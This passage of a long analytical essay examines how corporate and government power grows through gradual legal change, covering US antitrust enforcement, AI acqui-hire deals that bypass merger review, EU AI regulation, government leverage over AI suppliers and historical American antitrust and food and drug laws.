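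Hidden discontent, like latent opinion, can build up for years until a minor event brings it into the open. Kuran's account therefore only partly supports the argument that gradual change provokes no response, although the response might come too late for the people who lost most.

Kuran's model also fits some people better than others. Most voters in a democracy can criticise a technology company without risk. A supplier that depends on the company's orders has more reason to keep quiet, as does a start-up that rents computers from it or an official who hopes to work there. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so honest elections already reveal some of the preferences he assumes are hidden. But voters choose between parties with positions on dozens of issues, so the result reveals little about their views on a slow shift in power unless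 a party campaigns on it.

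## How can power shift while the law stays the same?

A company or government can gain power without a new law for anyone to oppose. A law's effect depends on the circumstances and on the people who apply it, and both can change while the text stays the same. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed the common patterns of gradual change. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen later tried to explain when each pattern occurs.

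### Four kinds of gradual change

- **Drift:** a rule keeps its wording while the world changes around it, so that its effect changes. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats there too, which helped it stay in power.
- **Layering:** new rules are added beside old ones and slowly alter what the whole does. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, hoping that these would gradually take over.
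- **Conversion:** an existing rule or agency is turned to a purpose it was not made for. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress aimed at business trusts. Corporations persuaded federal courts to apply it to labour unions.
- **Displacement:** new rules replace old ones, either at once or as people gradually abandon the old system, as when market institutions spread in China.

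Gradual change can also spread power out. The British House of Lords still exists, but it lost powers in 1911, gained appointed life members in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000.

The best-known study of drift, Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), found that American social insurance protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced, even though its main programmes hardly changed. Their designers had assumed a family that lived on one man's steady wage. From the 1970s, incomes became less stable, more job losses became permanent, and single-parent families became more common. Because the main programmes were still in place, many researchers in the 1990s thought that the US welfare state had survived conservative attacks.

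Some of this was inadvertent, but opponents of the welfare state also blocked attempts to update it. Hacker's clearest example is a little-noticed clause in a 1974 law on workplace benefits, which exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, partly to avoid sharing medical risks with other firms. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

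### When to expect each kind

Mahoney and Thelen predict the type of change from two conditions. One is the strength of the veto points, the places where defenders of the existing rule can block a change. The other is how much discretion the rule leaves to the people who interpret and enforce it. Hacker had used almost the same two conditions, but he reached different predictions, shown here in brackets:

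| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto points** | Layering (Hacker: drift) | Drift (Hacker: conversion) |
| **Weak veto points** | Displacement (Hacker: layering) | Conversion (Hacker: formal revision) |

In Mahoney and Thelen's version, opponents who can neither repeal a rule nor reinterpret it add new rules alongside it. If they can't repeal the rule but it leaves room for discretion, they can let it decay through neglect. Where veto points are weak, they replace the rule if it is precise and reinterpret it if it is vague.

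The two versions disagree in every cell, partly because they define drift differently. Mahoney and Thelen count lax enforcement as drift, and lax enforcement requires discretion. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use the word only when the rule and its interpretation both stay fixed. The table is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting what will happen. Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions "Bite"?*, adds that theories of this kind need a better account of when something counteracts gradual change. This is also the most important gap for anyone worried about concentrated power.

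### Why nobody gets the blame

Galvin and Hacker point out that blocking an update to a law is usually harder to see than passing a law, and harder to trace to anyone. To hold somebody responsible, voters would have to know what the blocked update would have done. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. By 2025, inflation had reduced what it buys by about a third, without a vote in Congress that members would have to defend.

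Conversion involves a decision, such as a court ruling, but the decision is often technical, and a judge can say that the law required it.

Pepper Culpepper's work on scandals assumes that companies do best on issues few voters follow. He called this "quiet politics" in his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which compared how European countries and Japan set the rules on corporate takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians deferred to their expertise and business dominated the committees that did much of the work. These advantages shrank once an issue became prominent. By this theory, drift and conversion help a company both by making the rules work more in its favour and by giving the public little to notice.

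But drift also creates opponents. Galvin and Hacker studied it in labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. In each case the losers adapted or formed new groups, and they often turned to places where their opponents could not block them. For example, about 30 states have set a minimum wage above the federal one. In health care and welfare, the drift eventually led to major legislation. These cases show that a response can build without voters understanding the details, as long as organised groups do. However, Galvin and Hacker chose cases in which the drift was long and consequential, so their results do not show how often smaller cases draw a response.

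### American antitrust since the 1970s

US antitrust law is a good test because Congress left the main statutes largely intact while their effect changed greatly. Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, collected figures on cases brought by the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and private parties:

| Cases per year | Earlier period | Later period |
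|---|---|---|
| Justice Department cases against Fortune 500 companies | 21 (1955–79) | 6 (1980–97) |
| Justice Department cases on monopolisation, exclusion of rivals and restrictions on suppliers or dealers | About 9 (1955–79) | About 1 (1980–97) |
| Justice Department criminal cases | 21 (1955–79) | 61 (1980–97) |
| FTC complaints under the Robinson–Patman Act | 19 (1961–80) | 0.3 (1981–2000) |
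| Private cases in federal courts | About 1,500 (1970s and early 1980s) | Just over 500 (2010) |

Prosecutors kept bringing cases, but they shifted their focus from large companies' market power to price-fixing, often by smaller firms. The Robinson–Patman Act, which limits suppliers' ability to give big buyers better prices than small ones, is still in force, although officials and commissions have recommended repealing or overhauling it at least four times.

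Much of the change came from the courts. From the 1970s the Supreme Court narrowed who could sue and demanded more evidence at the start of a case. It also stopped treating many practices as automatically illegal. Judges instead weighed the harm against the company's business reasons, under a test called the "rule of reason". Lancieri and colleagues cite a review of 222 such cases in federal courts, of which plaintiffs lost 221.

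The agencies also changed their own standards. Under their 1968 guidelines, a company with 15% of a highly concentrated market could not buy a rival with even 1%. New guidelines in 1982 were much more permissive, and the agencies raised the thresholds again in 2010. Neither change required Congress to amend the merger statute. The agencies used the same discretion to adopt stricter guidelines in 2023.

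Most of this was conversion, because judges and officials actively reinterpreted broad statutes that Congress would have found hard to rewrite. Hacker's version of the table predicts conversion in such a case. Mahoney and Thelen's version predicts drift, unless the veto points count as weak because nobody could easily overrule the Supreme Court. Someone who already knows the outcome can therefore classify the case to fit either version.

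There was also some drift, as FTC staffing fell relative to the economy. Between 1940 and 1980 the FTC had one employee for every $3 billion to $4 billion of US output, adjusted for inflation. By 2013 it had one for every $12 billion. In 1989 Congress introduced fees on merger filings to protect the agencies' budgets. Within a few years it had cut their regular funding and let the fees replace it, which almost nobody outside the field would have noticed.

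### Did voters ask for weaker enforcement?

Lancieri and colleagues find almost no sign that American voters wanted weaker antitrust enforcement. The share of Americans who thought that many of the largest companies should be broken up rose from 38% in 1959 to 53% in 1981. In a 2000 poll, 58% wanted tougher antitrust enforcement as companies merged and grew. The only party platforms since 1932 to criticise antitrust law were the Republican ones of 1992 and 1996. Both proposed looser rules for health care, and the party lost both elections.

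Officials who wanted weaker enforcement seem to have avoided asking for it openly. The Reagan administration considered asking Congress to repeal the main merger provision, but an adviser warned of the political risks and the administration never did. Confirmation hearings for the heads of the antitrust agencies also became shorter and vaguer. Their average length fell from about an hour under President Carter to 26 minutes under President Obama. Lancieri and colleagues judged that all five of Carter's nominees discussed antitrust substantively, compared with one of six in President Trump's first term. In a random sample of 20 nominations since 1970, only one hearing got its own article in the *New York Times*.

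This is consistent with quiet politics, but it does not prove that voters objected. No pollster asked the same question about enforcement throughout the period, and people can distrust big business without caring much about merger rules. Presidents stopped mentioning antitrust in their main speeches after 1980. They may have been hiding an unpopular policy, or the public may have lost interest.

Specialists and some politicians saw the change as it happened, but their objections did not reverse it. Senators from both parties challenged Reagan's nominees in 1981, and in 1987 they attacked Robert Bork's views on antitrust before rejecting him for the Supreme Court, mainly for other reasons. In this case, the early response failed mostly because too few people acted effectively.

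### Economists or big business?

According to the usual explanation, judges and officials changed their minds because economists did. Chicago School scholars argued that antitrust law should protect consumers and efficiency, and that many practices courts had condemned were harmless or useful. The central idea of a 1984 article by Frank Easterbrook was that wrongly condemning a useful practice is usually worse than wrongly allowing a harmful one, because competition tends to correct the second mistake. *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century* (2020) concludes that this idea appears to underlie most of the Supreme Court's recent antitrust decisions.

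Lancieri and colleagues reply that economists had largely moved beyond the Chicago view by the 1990s, but the law hardly followed. They argue that the view lasted because big companies promoted it and benefited from it.

Herbert Hovenkamp, one of two critics who answered in ProMarket, thinks small businesses and trade associations have had a more visible influence on antitrust than big business, and have often used it to keep prices up. A wholesale grocers' association got the Robinson–Patman Act passed, and its lawyer drafted the bill. He also points out that Americans may tell pollsters they dislike big companies, but they shop at chain stores. Both too much and too little enforcement can raise prices.

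Jonathan Baker, also in ProMarket, attributes the change to a shift from a centre-left to a centre-right governing coalition that still wanted widely shared growth. He says there is no direct evidence that lobbying changed enforcement outcomes. Newer economics also sometimes worked against large companies. For example, the theory that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it supported the government's monopoly case against Microsoft.

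Lancieri and colleagues make a strong case that voters gave no clear mandate for the decline, but a weaker case that business caused it. Economic ideas and business money pushed in the same direction in the 1970s and 1980s, so their effects are hard to separate. If Hovenkamp is right, much of the change helped consumers, and the lack of a backlash needs little explanation. But under either account, unelected officials and judges greatly reduced a major legal check on corporate power without a vote in which the public could have rejected the change.

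### AI deals outside merger review

In the United States, companies usually have to notify the antitrust agencies before a large acquisition and wait while they review it. In 2025 this requirement generally applied to purchases worth more than $126.4 million. The threshold rises automatically as the economy grows, so this part of the law is protected from drift, unlike the minimum wage.

But the notice rules cover purchases of assets and voting shares, and an AI start-up's main assets are often a few dozen researchers and the technology they know how to build. A larger company can hire the researchers and pay for a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and neither step ordinarily requires notice. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion, 19 times the threshold, to license technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding software, and hired its chief executive and several researchers.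 In December the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar agreement, reportedly worth $20 billion, with Groq, a rival AI chip designer. In June 2025 Meta instead bought 49% of the data company Scale AI in non-voting shares for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive.

This is drift, because the notice rules stayed the same while it became easier to take the most valuable part of a company without buying the company. As with the employers' health plans, the companies that benefit don't need a new law, so they will probably just try to block any update to the existing rules. This prediction would be wrong if Congress or the agencies extended the notice rules without much of a fight.

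Calling it drift can also make the change sound more accidental than it was, because lawyers design these deals. Mahoney and Thelen would call the companies "parasitic", meaning that they follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Regulators can still act in some cases. US agencies can challenge some deals that companies did not have to report to them. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, together with a licence, counted as a merger, but it cleared the deal. When an agency has the authority to act and doesn't use it, an outdated rule only partly explains the outcome, because the agency also chose not to act.

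### Rules written for products and platforms

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that governments regulate AI by treating it as something familiar, such as a product or an online platform. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them. Regulators therefore tend to examine a system after its developer has made the main design choices, and pay less attention to who controls the models and computing power. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models cover matters such as safety, copyright and transparency, but not how few developers there are.

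The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on dominant online platforms, is a better example of drift than the AI Act, which left out concentration from the start even though a few companies already dominated the field in 2024. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a service is dominant partly from its number of users, which suits a social network better than a cloud provider with fewer but larger customers. That mismatch became more important as AI developers came to depend on cloud computing. The law also lets the European Commission look beyond the numbers, and in November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the strictest rules anyway. When a rule gives officials this much discretion, they can keep it up to date without an amendment if they want to.

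Voluntary codes are closer to layering. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If officials come to treat the code as all that the law requires, the developers who helped shape it will have influenced what the law means. Until then, calling the code "layering" only means that it exists beside the law. New layers can also make rules stricter, as when California in 2025 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already been publishing voluntarily.

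### Old powers with new uses

Governments can gain power over companies by using existing laws for new purposes. US export controls exist mainly to protect national security, but in August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The same month, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with money it had promised as subsidies. In July, President Trump had ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, using government purchasing to influence the models' output.

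The sharpest conflict came in early 2026, when the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", using powers Congress designed to stop adversaries from sabotaging military technology. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measure in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel one.

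The theory helps identify laws that are easy to convert, such as national security laws, which give officials wide discretion. It does not explain why officials used these powers when they did. Conversion can also happen openly. The administration announced most of these measures itself, and the dispute with Anthropic went to court within weeks. Conversion may be easiest to miss when an agency or court does it case by case, as in antitrust.

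### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A government may also find it hard to restrain a company whose systems it needs. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a loop in the United States in which agencies hand complex work to technology companies and lose the ability to do it themselves. The companies gain political leverage from this dependence and use it to win more work. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that earlier corporate giants, such as the United Fruit Company and the oil majors, influenced the government from outside. Cloud and AI companies now run systems that the government uses to store records, analyse information and carry out policy.

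Dependence on a supplier can begin with what looks like a bargain. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that builds its work around a model may find it expensive to leave when the price goes up. As with drift, no law has to change for this to happen, but the term "drift" adds little here because the cause is the growing cost of switching suppliers, not a rule that failed to keep up.

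Späth and Molinero Junior make a more convincing case for many channels of influence than for the operation of the whole loop. To demonstrate the loop, they would need cases in which an agency treated a company better because the agency could not manage without it. The dispute with Anthropic is evidence against a strong version of the claim. The government ordered its agencies to stop using a leading supplier, gave the military six months to do so, and reached an agreement with OpenAI almost at once.

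A company can threaten to withdraw a service for which the government has no ready substitute, as happened in spaceflight in June 2025. When President Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Elon Musk's companies, Musk said that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had no other American spacecraft in regular service for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. In AI, the US government had contracts with four leading developers by July 2025, so it could turn to another if one refused its terms. It would have much less leverage if it wanted to impose a rule that all four opposed.

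## Did earlier laws against corporate power need a crisis?

The antitrust laws that American judges and officials began narrowing in the 1970s are also evidence of how societies respond to slow change. Congress passed the main ones between 1887 and 1914 and closed a large gap in them in 1950. If only disasters and scandals produce a political response, each law should have followed one.

In this test, a trigger is a sudden, harmful event, or the sudden exposure of harm, that became widely known in the two years before the decisive vote or lawsuit. The two-year limit is arbitrary. It also matters who had already organised, whether they had a proposal ready, and how long the response took.

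### Railways and trusts

After the Civil War, American railways had a monopoly on many short routes, and they gave large shippers discounts that farmers could not get. In the 1870s a farmers' movement, the Grange, won enough influence in western and southern states to get railway regulation passed. But the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the state commissions as ineffective and even corrupt. Congress considered more than 150 railway bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*.

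The nearest thing to a trigger was the Supreme Court's ruling in the Wabash case in October 1886. The Court decided that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which left nobody regulating them. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* credits the ruling with finally getting a bill through Congress. But the Senate and the House had each passed a version some months earlier and only had to reconcile the two. The ruling was not a disaster, and it probably sped up a response that was already well under way.

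The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates and created a commission to oversee the railways. The legal historian James Ely, a contributor to *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* (Kearney, Speta and colleagues), explains that the law made little difference because the commission could not set rates and had to go to court when a railway ignored its orders. The courts then reheard the evidence. In 1903 the commission complained that its orders had "no binding effect". Congress did not give it the power to set rates until 1906. Ely doubts that Congress was ever very serious about regulating the railways, and thinks the commission's political use was to satisfy public demand for control.

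The Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, took much less time. In 1882 Standard Oil's owners put their companies under a single board of trustees, and producers of sugar, whiskey and cottonseed oil soon copied the arrangement. Farmers and small businesses such as grocers objected, and EBSCO reports that eighteen states had some form of antitrust law by 1891. Both major parties made antimonopoly promises in their 1888 platforms, and Senator John Sherman introduced his first antitrust bill that year. The act became law in July 1890, with only one senator voting against it.

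No disaster came before the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Gordon, in *Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)*, mentions an economic depression that inflamed opinion against big companies, but farmers had been complaining about low prices for years. Gordon also warns that it is unclear why the law was approved. Some historians suspect that Republicans wanted to look tough on trusts in the year they raised tariffs.

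The Sherman Act was also weak at first. Its language was broad, as Phillips Sawyer (2019) notes in *US Antitrust Law and Policy in Historical Perspective*, so its effect depended heavily on how judges interpreted it. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that controlled over 90% of American sugar refining, ruling that manufacturing was not commerce. Over the next decade more than 1,800 manufacturing firms disappeared into mergers.

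Both laws contradict the claim that legislatures act only after a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence that slow agitation restrains corporations. Legislators who face steady pressure but no emergency can pass a vague law and leave the courts to decide what it means.

### Standard Oil, forty years on

John D. Rockefeller's opponents could act quickly when they saw a threat. Early in 1872, Pennsylvania's oil producers discovered that a group of refiners, including Rockefeller, had secretly arranged for the railways to charge everyone else more. The producers stopped selling the group their oil, and within weeks the state legislature revoked the charter of the company behind the scheme. But during those weeks Rockefeller bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, and the protest did not undo the purchases. By about 1880, his company refined roughly 90% of American oil.

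State prosecutors tried to break up Standard Oil and failed. When Ohio took legal action against the company in 1892, Rockefeller re-formed it under New Jersey's more favorable laws, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*.

The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been one of the Pennsylvania oilmen, then told the history of Standard Oil in 19 instalments in *McClure's Magazine*, from November 1902 to October 1904. Much of her material was decades old and came from court records and official hearings, so the series was more a history of how a company had become powerful than the exposure of a scandal. The experiments on bank scandals did not test whether such a history can move the public, but Tarbell's series suggests that it can if it is written well enough and has villains.

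The government's campaign was already under way when Tarbell's first instalment appeared. President Theodore Roosevelt had sued a giant railway combination months before, in early 1902. In 1903 Congress created a Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies, after Roosevelt told reporters about telegrams in which Standard Oil's side had urged senators to oppose it. The bureau reported on Standard Oil's secret railway rates in May 1906, and the government sued the company that November. Under the two-year rule, Tarbell finished slightly too early to count as the trigger, and the bureau's report was part of the response. Prosecutors did not need a new law because they could use the Sherman Act.

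In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, about thirty years after it had come to dominate refining. This is good evidence that a late response can still work, which is the most important point in this history for the argument about gradual change. The evidence is imperfect, because new oilfields had brought in rivals such as Gulf and Texaco, and Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65%. Its shareholders also received stock in all the new companies, so Rockefeller kept about a quarter of each and grew richer. Finally, Standard had bought plenty of influence but did not control the judges who decided the case.

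### The money trust

The Panic of 1907 was as clear a trigger for legislation as any. That October, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, and the banker J. P. Morgan organised the rescue, which strengthened his own position. Congress acted within eight months, but its law of May 1908 only set up a commission to study the system and allowed banks to issue emergency currency. Congress did not create a central bank until it passed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913, six years after the panic.

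By then many politicians were as worried about Morgan as about bank runs. In 1912 a House committee under Arsène Pujo began to investigate the "money trust", and Morgan testified that December. The committee reported in February 1913 that partners in Morgan's firm and directors of four allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies. These ties had built up over many years and were not a new disaster, but counting them turned a vague suspicion into a number that newspapers could print. The yes-or-no chart of whether the lake froze made a gradual change clear in a similar way.

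The Clayton Act of October 1914 limited shared directorships and stopped companies from buying a competitor's shares if this would substantially reduce competition. A companion law created the FTC. A Supreme Court ruling and the 1912 presidential election probably mattered as much as the hearings. In the Standard Oil case, the Court had decided that the Sherman Act banned only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, and many in Congress thought this left judges too much discretion. Then all three leading candidates in 1912 campaigned on what to do about trusts, and the winner, Woodrow Wilson, had a Democratic majority in both chambers. The panic explains why Congress took up banking reform, but a scheduled election better explains the antitrust laws.

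### Bad meat and poisoned medicine

Congress had considered national food bills for years before it passed the food laws of 1906. In the familiar story, it acted because Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* revealed the filth in Chicago's meat-packing plants and disgusted the public. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes the earlier attempts, starting with a bill that a senator introduced in 1890. A weaker version passed the Senate in 1892, but cottonseed oil producers, whose oil went into cheap lard, had it stopped in the House. Later bills failed because the makers of two rival kinds of baking powder each feared a law that favoured the other, and the makers of straight and blended whiskey were similarly divided. Women's clubs, temperance campaigners and the government chemist Harvey Wiley kept pressing for a law, and Wiley tested preservatives on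 a "poison squad" of Agriculture Department employees.

In the autumn of 1905 *Collier's* magazine ran a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opiates. Law and Libecap compared a Senate vote before the series with one after it. In March 1903, 32% of senators voted to consider a food and drug bill. In February 1906, 71% voted to pass a similar one. In the first vote, senators were significantly less likely to support the bill if their states produced a lot of patent medicine or made blended whiskey. By the second, neither link was statistically significant, and senators from states with a strong temperance movement had become significantly more likely to vote yes. Law and Libecap conclude that the journalism broke the deadlock by giving consumers a reason to lobby and making it more damaging for politicians to obstruct the bill.

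That is plausible, but the statistics are weaker than they look. A link can be statistically significant in one vote and not in the next without having changed much. The published margins of error are wide enough that the shifts for patent medicine and temperance could both be due to chance. The shift for blended whiskey is clearer, but it depends on six senators from three states. Only four senators voted no in 1906, so most of the 29% who did not vote yes must have been absent, which means the analysis partly measures attendance.

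The timing is even worse for *The Jungle*, which came out as a book a few days after the Senate voted on the food and drug bill on 21 February 1906. A socialist newspaper had serialised the novel in 1905, but the national outcry came with the book. Sinclair had wanted readers to care about the workers, and Journalism in Action quotes his complaint about the public's reaction: "by accident I hit it in the stomach." The outcry probably helped the bill through the House in June, and it led directly to a separate law on meat inspection. Neither law made the big meat packers smaller or easier to do without.

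The 1938 drug law best fits the argument that governments need a disaster before they act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new generation of investigative journalists and consumer groups tried to replace the 1906 law, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes the five-year struggle that followed. By 1937 they had settled most of the disputes, but the bill had stalled in Congress, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

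That September a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety, and no law required it to. The liquid killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. FDA inspectors could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. An added section required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

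Slower poisonings had not produced a law. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. These deaths were scattered over a long period, like the road deaths that Kingdon contrasts with air crashes. Comparing them with the elixir deaths is about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers, since the country, the law and the type of harm were the same. But the elixir deaths also differed in having a single culprit, in including many children, and in happening when a bill was nearly finished.

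But Massengill was a reckless firm, not a dominant one, and the 1938 law dealt with dangerous products. The case where a disaster mattered most therefore has the least to do with concentrated power.

### A merger law without a scandal

The Clayton Act covered purchases of a competitor's shares but not of its factories and other assets. In 1926 the Supreme Court widened this gap by ruling that the FTC could not undo a merger if the buyer had used the shares to take over the assets before the FTC acted. Companies arranged their mergers accordingly, and for more than twenty years the FTC asked Congress without success to fix the law.

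In 1948 the FTC reported that about 2,450 manufacturing and mining companies had disappeared through mergers since 1940, and warned that giant corporations might eventually take over the country. The Celler–Kefauver Act closed the gap in the Clayton Act in December 1950. The encyclopedia entry *Antitrust Legislation* attributes the new law to court decisions that had weakened the Clayton Act. The Supreme Court said in 1962 that Congress's main motive had been fear of "a rising tide of economic concentration".

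This is the clearest counterexample to the argument. Officials measured a slow trend and persuaded Congress to act on it. The new law was strong enough that the government used it in 1966 to defeat a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains with a combined 7.5% of the market.

A defender of the argument could reply that the law's sponsors repeatedly warned about Nazi Germany, where they thought concentrated industry had helped Hitler. The war may have made an abstract danger easier to believe in, though it was hardly a trigger for a law on American mergers. Some economists also objected at the time that the recent mergers had barely raised concentration, so Congress may have relied on the wrong evidence for a justified concern. It also took 24 years to reverse a single bad ruling.

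### A century of growing companies

None of these laws stopped large companies from becoming more important. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised the tables in which the US tax authority has sorted businesses by size since 1918. From these size groups they estimated how much of the corporate economy belonged to the largest companies:

| Share of all US corporations' total | Start | End |
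|---|---|---|
| Assets of the largest 1% | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Assets of the largest 0.1% | 47% (1931) | 88% (2018) |
| Sales of the largest 1% | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Net income of the most profitable 1% | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |

The share held by the largest 0.1% rose 41 percentage points in 87 years, just under half a point a year. Someone comparing it with its level five years earlier would usually have seen a rise of only two or three points. Economists seem to have had a shifting baseline too. Kwon and colleagues observe that recent discussions often treat rising concentration as new, though it had been going on for a century. The tax authority had been publishing the figures all along, but apparently nobody had put them together.

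The table does not measure concentrated power. The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the largest 0.1% went from about 460 companies to about 5,800, which is not a small group. Kwon and colleagues say they do not measure market power. A chain that opens shops in every town becomes larger nationally, but it may give each town more choice. Profits as a share of sales have not risen over the long term, as they probably would have if companies' power to overcharge had grown steadily. The trend in manufacturing is closer to what critics of big business feared. The 100 largest manufacturing firms' share of the sector's assets rose from around 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s.

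Congress did respond to the trend, with the Celler–Kefauver Act, but the law had little visible effect on it. The largest 1% of corporations held an average of 74% of corporate assets in the 1950s and 85% in the 1970s, a rise of 11 points in the years when merger enforcement was at its strictest. Their share rose by another eight points by the 1990s, after enforcement had weakened. The trend might have been steeper without the law, or companies may have grown mostly by building and by entering new markets, which no merger law prevents. The data can't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that Congress can notice a slow change, pass a strong law about it and still not stop it.

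### The crises that histories leave out

Scholars of regulation commonly say that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, as *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) points out. One reason they say so is that histories of reform usually start from a law that passed and work backwards. This approach leads historians of the 1938 drug law to the elixir deaths, but not to the dinitrophenol deaths, which prompted no law.

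To find out whether crises make laws more likely, a historian has to count the crises that led to no law and the quiet years, as well as the laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress passed eight laws in eighty years, six of them in two-year periods that included a crisis. If 30 of the 40 two-year periods included a crisis, then Congress passed a law in six of those 30 and in two of the ten without a crisis. Both rates are 20%, so laws were no more likely in periods with a crisis, even though most of them passed in such periods.

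Many crises in the late nineteenth century did not lead to a law against corporate power. About 100 people died in the railway strike of 1877, but Congress did not regulate the railways for another ten years. The Panic of 1893 began one of the worst depressions in American history, and the great wave of mergers followed. A study of disasters in 85 countries found no link between worse disasters and better policy.

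Studying only laws that passed also exaggerates how well slow agitation works, because it leaves out the movements that never won one. The laws discussed here are not a random sample either. The Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking three months after a nationwide bank panic, so including it would support the argument that governments need a crisis. Including the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, which wholesale grocers lobbied for, would weaken that argument. With so few cases, one or two additions change the balance, so it makes more sense to ask how each law came about than to count the laws on each side.

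### Movements with something to lose

The drug law of 1938 fits the argument that laws against corporate power need a crisis. The food laws of 1906 fit it in part, since exposés helped pass bills that had stalled for years. The laws of 1913 and 1914 provide mixed evidence. The Interstate Commerce Act, the Sherman Act, the Standard Oil case and the Celler–Kefauver Act all contradict at least the strict form of the argument, that governments respond only to sudden events.

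Most of the cases involved an organised movement, whether or not they involved a disaster. Farmers knew without a disaster that the railways were overcharging them, because they paid the rates every season. Oil producers and grocers could also see what they were losing. Slow change drew a response when it kept costing the same people money and those people were organised. The exception is the 1950 law, for which officials made most of the case, using statistics. The slow growth of large companies in general had no comparable group of victims, which may be why it met so little resistance.

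The responses were also mostly slow. In Epoch AI's example, two companies take five years to dominate AI compute. Of the four cases that clearly contradict the argument, only the Sherman Act went from first proposal to result within that time, and it did very little in its first decade.

| Law or case | How long power had been building | Trigger within two years | Who had organised | Proposal and time taken |
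|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | About 20 years | None, but a court ruling added urgency | Farmers, merchants | Over 150 bills in nearly 20 years |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | About 8 years | None | Farmers, small businesses | Two years from the first Sherman bill |
| Food laws, 1906 | Adulteration, not power, was the main issue | Exposés of medicines and meat | Women's groups, doctors, rival producers, federal chemists | 16 years from the 1890 food bill |
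| Standard Oil break-up, 1911 | About 40 years | None | Oil producers, state prosecutors | Existing law; four and a half years from the federal lawsuit |
| Federal Reserve, Clayton and FTC Acts, 1913–14 | About 15 years | None; the panic was six years earlier | Farmers, small businesses, reformers in both parties | Six to seven years from the panic |
| Drug law, 1938 | No dominant company involved | Elixir deaths | FDA, consumer groups, journalists | Five years, the last eight months after the deaths |
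| Celler–Kefauver Act, 1950 | 24 years from the ruling that widened the gap | None | FTC and its allies in Congress | More than 20 years of FTC requests |

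## When do citizens resist a government that gathers power step by step?

The farmers and oil producers who fought American corporations could turn to legislatures and courts that the companies did not control. Citizens who want to restrain their own government may not have that advantage. Political scientists call it "democratic backsliding" when an elected government weakens democratic constraints step by step.

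### From coups to legal steps

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, traces how attacks on democracy have changed. During the Cold War, soldiers often seized power, or an elected president suspended the constitution in one stroke. Five elected leaders suspended the constitution this way in the 1990s, but from 2000 to 2013 it happened in only one democracy, Niger. A more common method now is "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through legal channels.

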